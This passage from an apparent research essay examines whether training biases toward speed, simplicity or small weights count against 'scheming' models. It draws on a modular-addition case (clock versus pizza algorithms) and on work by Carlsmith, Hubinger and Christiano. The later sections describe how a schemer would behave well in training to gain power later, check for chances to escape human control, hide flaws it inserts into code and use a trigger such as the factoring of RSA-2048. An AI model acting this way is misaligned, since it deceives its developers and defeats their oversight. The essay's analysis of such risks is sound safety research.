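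Language models also behave differently depending on how designers set up the loop. *From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2026) reports that looped models rely more on their late layers than standard models of equal total depth do. *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (Kolokolov, 2026) varied the number of passes during training. Later passes became small corrections to the first when some training steps used only one pass, but each pass kept the strength of a full layer when every step used at least two. If a model's later passes make only small corrections, this may therefore be because its training sometimes required an answer after the first pass.

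### Clock and pizza

Modular addition can be solved by either of two algorithms, both of which fit in a single layer. The task is to add two numbers and wrap around at a fixed value p, as on a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small Transformers on this task with p = 59.

Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle, so that a number a has the angle wa, where w is a multiple of 2π/p. The clock algorithm adds the angles of the two inputs using trigonometric identities such as:

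cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

This requires multiplying one input by the other, which attention can do. The pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle. For any given answer, all these midpoints lie on one line through the center, and the network can find the right line using absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily. The scores for a possible answer c are:

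clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza score is a weakness because it is close to zero when the inputs lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the center, and so do 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. Networks make up for this by using several circles with different values of w. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. When they kept three, it was 91.4%.

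The next table covers the step that turns two input points into one output point, using the simplest version of each algorithm. Each multiplication or absolute value counts as one operation, and scaling by constants is not counted.

| | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Serial depth | 2 | 4 |
| Circuit size, per circle | 6 operations | 10 operations |
| Likely norm | Grows as attention gets weaker | Hardly depends on attention |
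| Description length | A short formula | A slightly longer formula |

By this count, which treats multiplication as a single step, the clock algorithm is faster, smaller and shorter to describe than the pizza algorithm. If a network had to build multiplication from ReLU units, the clock algorithm would need many more operations, and the pizza algorithm would be faster.

To find out what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues mixed each network's learned attention pattern with a constant one in different proportions. Networks with mostly learned attention used the clock algorithm, and those with mostly constant attention used the pizza algorithm, with a sharp transition in between. Wider networks needed a larger share of learned attention to use the clock algorithm. The researchers attribute this to extra width improving the linear layers more than it improves attention.

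Changing the mixture doesn't change the number of operations in either algorithm, so running time can't explain the switch, but parameter norm and ease of discovery can. If learned attention makes up only a tenth of the mixture, other weights must be larger to produce the same product, and the gradients that reach the attention weights are smaller.

These two algorithms don't cover everything the networks learned. Only about a third of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6% to 12% of the networks with two to four layers did. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks both carry out a single, more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. If so, the networks differ in how they carry out its steps, and which version a network learns depends on which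 operations its architecture makes easy.

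## What each explanation implies for the speed argument against scheming

A model is scheming if it behaves well in training in order to gain power later. A speed prior might disfavor such a model because scheming takes extra reasoning. Whether training penalizes that reasoning depends on which of the four explanations is right.

### Extra reasoning and its cost

The speed argument has three premises:

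1. A schemer does reasoning that other models can skip.
2. That reasoning has a cost.
3. Training selects against the cost.

In support of the first, Carlsmith describes several things a schemer has to think about. It must conclude from its long-term goal that it should do well in training. It must also check, often and accurately enough, whether it could now escape human control. If it undermines its developers in the meantime, for example by inserting flaws into code, it must hide this too, though it can avoid that work by waiting.

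This reasoning may take little computation. A capable model might only need to notice that doing well now protects its goals, and it might easily tell real opportunities from traps. Carlsmith finds the second claim less plausible. He compares a schemer to someone planning a crime in a surveillance state where the police constantly set traps. Deciding that an opportunity is real would take a lot of checking, and too much checking would interfere with the model's task.

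The third premise could hold without a speed prior, since extra reasoning may lower the reward by using computation that the model could have spent on the task. The premise depends on a speed prior only if the extra reasoning doesn't change the reward.

Carlsmith makes a rough estimate for an imagined network with 1,000 layers that performs up to 10,000 steps in sequence. If deciding to do well in training takes ten steps, and the model starts its task only afterward, scheming uses about 0.1% of the available computation, which is equivalent to losing one layer. Suppose limited depth adds 0.1 to this network's loss. By the 1/L rule that Liu and colleagues proposed for language models, losing one layer would add about 0.0001 more.

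Training would have to be sensitive to very small differences in speed for the speed argument to matter. Carlsmith acknowledges that other factors, such as when developers stop training, could easily have a larger effect. Scheming could also add almost no time if the model reasons about it in parallel with its task, or remembers the conclusion from an earlier pass.

### The case that schemers are simpler

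Simplicity may favor schemers. Many different long-term goals would lead a model to scheme, so training could select whichever is shortest to specify. A model that directly wants what its developers reward needs a goal that matches the reward, and that goal may be complicated.

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger treats a model as a combination of knowledge about the world, a planning procedure and a goal. He assumes that the knowledge and the planning procedure are the same in every model, so only the length of the goal differs. A schemer must also represent what its developers want, but it can compute this each time it runs. The result exists only in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes during a pass, so it takes up no space in the weights.

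Carlsmith doubts that a simpler goal saves many parameters. A schemer has to understand concepts such as honesty to imitate good behavior, so its goal only needs to point to a concept the model already represents. If there are 2⁵⁰ such concepts, an efficient pointer takes at most 50 bits on average. At one parameter per bit, the simplest goal would save around 50 parameters, or one part in 20 billion for a model with a trillion parameters.

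Carlsmith estimates that even if the model had to represent honesty from scratch, this would take at most about a million parameters, or 0.0001% of the total. He guesses that these parameters matter less than the 0.1% of computation that scheming uses.

The comparison assumes that a given percentage of computation matters about as much as the same percentage of parameters. Levin's measure, which adds program length to the logarithm of running time, gives the opposite result. Running 0.1% longer adds only about 0.0014 bits to the score, while a goal that is one bit shorter subtracts about 700 times as much. Nobody has shown that gradient descent trades off speed and simplicity in either of these ways.

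The simplicity argument also has the odd implication that if "maximize hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, strong selection for simplicity should produce a schemer with that goal, even if hydrogen never mattered in training. Carlsmith is skeptical of this, partly because it ignores the path training takes.

### Storing a conclusion or working it out again

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* compares three imagined programs. One is honest and directly pursues a goal that fits the training task. The other two are schemers that divide the work differently between what they store and what they compute:

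| | Honest program | Fast schemer | Simple schemer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored in the weights | A goal that fits the task | The same goal, a secret goal, and a test for having left training | One short long-term goal |
| Extra work on each run | None | Running the test | Working out why to cooperate and what training rewards |

The fast schemer might check whether anyone has published the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number used as a challenge in cryptography. This program is longer and slower than the honest one, so it ranks below it under any combination of speed and simplicity.

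The simple schemer is slower than the honest program but may be shorter. Which one wins depends on whether storing a conclusion takes more resources than deriving it again on every run. The post suggests, but only as an intuition, that storing takes fewer, because a search has to consider several candidates before it finds the right one.

Memory that lasts from one run to the next could remove most of the simple schemer's extra work. But Carlsmith points out that a remembered conclusion also takes up space, so the schemer may be more complex instead of slower. If a model stores the conclusion "do well in training" in its weights, training could also keep that conclusion and discard the goal that led to it, so that the model is no longer a schemer.

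### The smallest circuit can be deceptive

In *Open question* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a schemer. He suspected that it could not. If a circuit reasons its way to the conclusion that it should predict well, a smaller circuit could skip the reasoning and start from the conclusion. This is hard to prove because a circuit might contain the reasoning in a cryptographically scrambled form, and no efficient procedure could then find and remove it.

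*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019) shows that the smallest circuit for a task can behave deceptively if two assumptions hold. The first is that, for some set of tasks, the smallest circuit searches for a good policy (a rule for choosing actions) for whichever task it faces, then runs that policy. The second is that the search finds a deceptive policy on one of these tasks. The proof combines all the tasks into one large task and shows that the same circuit is still the smallest.

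The weak point in Christiano's intuition is that a small search procedure doesn't necessarily find small or fast policies. Even if a strong penalty removes all unnecessary reasoning from the outer circuit, it doesn't necessarily remove it from the policies the circuit finds. If the search favors simple policies, for example, the simplicity argument for scheming applies again to those policies.

One reader asked why the smallest circuit would search, since it could contain the finished policies and a rule for choosing between them. Hubinger replied that a list of policies grows with the number of tasks, while a learning procedure stays the same size. The reader agreed that a plain lookup table would lose on an unlimited set of tasks, but still expected built-in heuristics to beat a search.

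Another reader noticed that the proof uses no facts about search or deception, so it would work for any other property a circuit might have on one of the tasks. The proof therefore shows how to turn a set of tasks into one task, and the case for deception depends on the two assumptions. These are plausible, but neither the post nor the discussion establishes them. The result does show that selecting for small circuits would not guarantee safety, even if training could do it perfectly.

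### Which explanations penalize the extra reasoning

A preference for short descriptions penalizes adding new code, but not running existing code again. If a model already plans to solve difficult tasks, it may need little new code to plan how to get through training. A test for whether it has left training does need new code, so this preference counts against the fast schemer and may favor the simple one.

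Pressure toward simplicity could also remove parts of a schemer that training never uses. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) notes that a simpler model would lack any circuitry for giving up reward in situations that never arise during training. Without that circuitry, a schemer might become a model that only pursues reward.

As with parity, a preference for small weights penalizes scheming's extra steps in an untied network but hardly at all in a looped one. Suppose scheming takes ten extra steps, and the squared weights for each step add up to 10. These steps then add 100 to the sum of squared weights in an untied network. In a looped network they add at most 10, and perhaps nothing if the looped block already serves another purpose.

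Written reasoning works like a loop because every token passes through the same weights, so a model can reason for longer without larger weights. A preference for small weights therefore does little to discourage scheming in a model that reasons in writing. Weight decay could still shrink the weights that encode a schemer's unused plans for defecting, but this effect would not depend on how long those plans take to run.

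If ease of discovery determines what networks learn, how training reaches a schemer matters more than how fast the schemer runs. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger describes a route that could make schemers easy to find. A model first learns a rough goal, such as collecting gold coins, and then comes to understand how its training works. Extending the goal to coins in the distant future is a small change, but it gives the model a reason to do whatever training rewards. Correcting the goal would take many small changes, each with less benefit than the last.

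The opposite could happen if the model's goal becomes accurate before the model understands its training. Becoming a schemer would then bring no improvement, so gradient descent would not push the model toward scheming. Hubinger considers this order unlikely for complex goals. The extra reasoning might even help a model learn. A comment on *Physics of RL* (2026) suggests that models that reason explicitly about reward may find effective strategies sooner than those that don't.

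Only a true preference for speed penalizes running time itself, and the effect depends on how one measures speed. A preference for low serial depth wouldn't penalize reasoning that runs in parallel with the task, while a preference for small circuits would.

*Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (2022) compares penalizing the maximum number of steps a model takes with penalizing the average. Suppose half of a model's tasks take 100 steps and the other half take 40, and scheming adds 10 steps to a task. If the model schemes only on the short tasks, its maximum stays at 100 but its average rises from 70 to 75, so a penalty on the maximum would not discourage this scheming. Hubinger expects a penalty on the average to discourage deception on easy inputs, but he thinks deception could remain the easiest approach on inputs that already need complex reasoning.

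A preference for low circuit depth could also remove a schemer's ability to defect. *Training trace priors and speed priors* explains that, under such a preference, a stored constant replaces any computation that adds depth and always gives the same result in training. If the answer to "should I defect now?" is always "no" during training, the network would store "no" instead of computing the answer.

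The same process can remove useful computation, as in the parity shortcut, which ignores bits that are always zero in training. *The behavioral selection model* suggests speed might favor a patchwork of narrow habits over both schemers and models that seek reward directly. A speed preference strong enough to prevent scheming could still produce a model that behaves badly in new situations.

### Explicit penalties on length

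One reader of *The behavioral selection model* questioned whether speed is a prior, since slow reasoning seems to matter only if it lowers the reward. According to the reply, a length penalty does work through the reward, but SGD might also have some bias toward shorter serial computations within a forward pass. So if models scheme less under a length penalty, that is not evidence of a built-in speed prior.

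*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a simple version of such a penalty:

reward = 1 − γ × (number of tokens) for a right answer, and 0 for a wrong one

With a length penalty γ of 0.0001 per token, a correct answer of 1,000 tokens gets a reward of 0.9. Adding 50 tokens of reasoning about how to survive training reduces this to 0.895. Under GRPO, even this small difference can have a large effect. If every answer in a group is correct, and half are 1,000 tokens long and half 1,050, dividing by the standard deviation gives the shorter answers an advantage of +1 and the longer ones −1, whereas every advantage would be zero without the penalty.

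But the penalty applies to all written reasoning, whether or not it concerns scheming. *Think Dense, Not Long* reports that simply adding the penalty to the reward for right answers often makes models perform worse. The penalty also doesn't count computation within a single forward pass, so a model could avoid it by doing the extra reasoning there, if the reasoning is short enough to fit.

Shorter reasoning could also make models less honest. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that language models were more likely to be honest when they reasoned before answering, and that longer reasoning increased the effect. The study covers deception in general, not scheming. Its explanation is that dishonest answers are less stable than honest ones. As evidence, it reports that rewording the question or adding noise to a model's activations also reversed dishonest answers disproportionately often. Longer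 reasoning may therefore help partly by giving a dishonest answer more chances to change, and a length penalty would reduce those chances.
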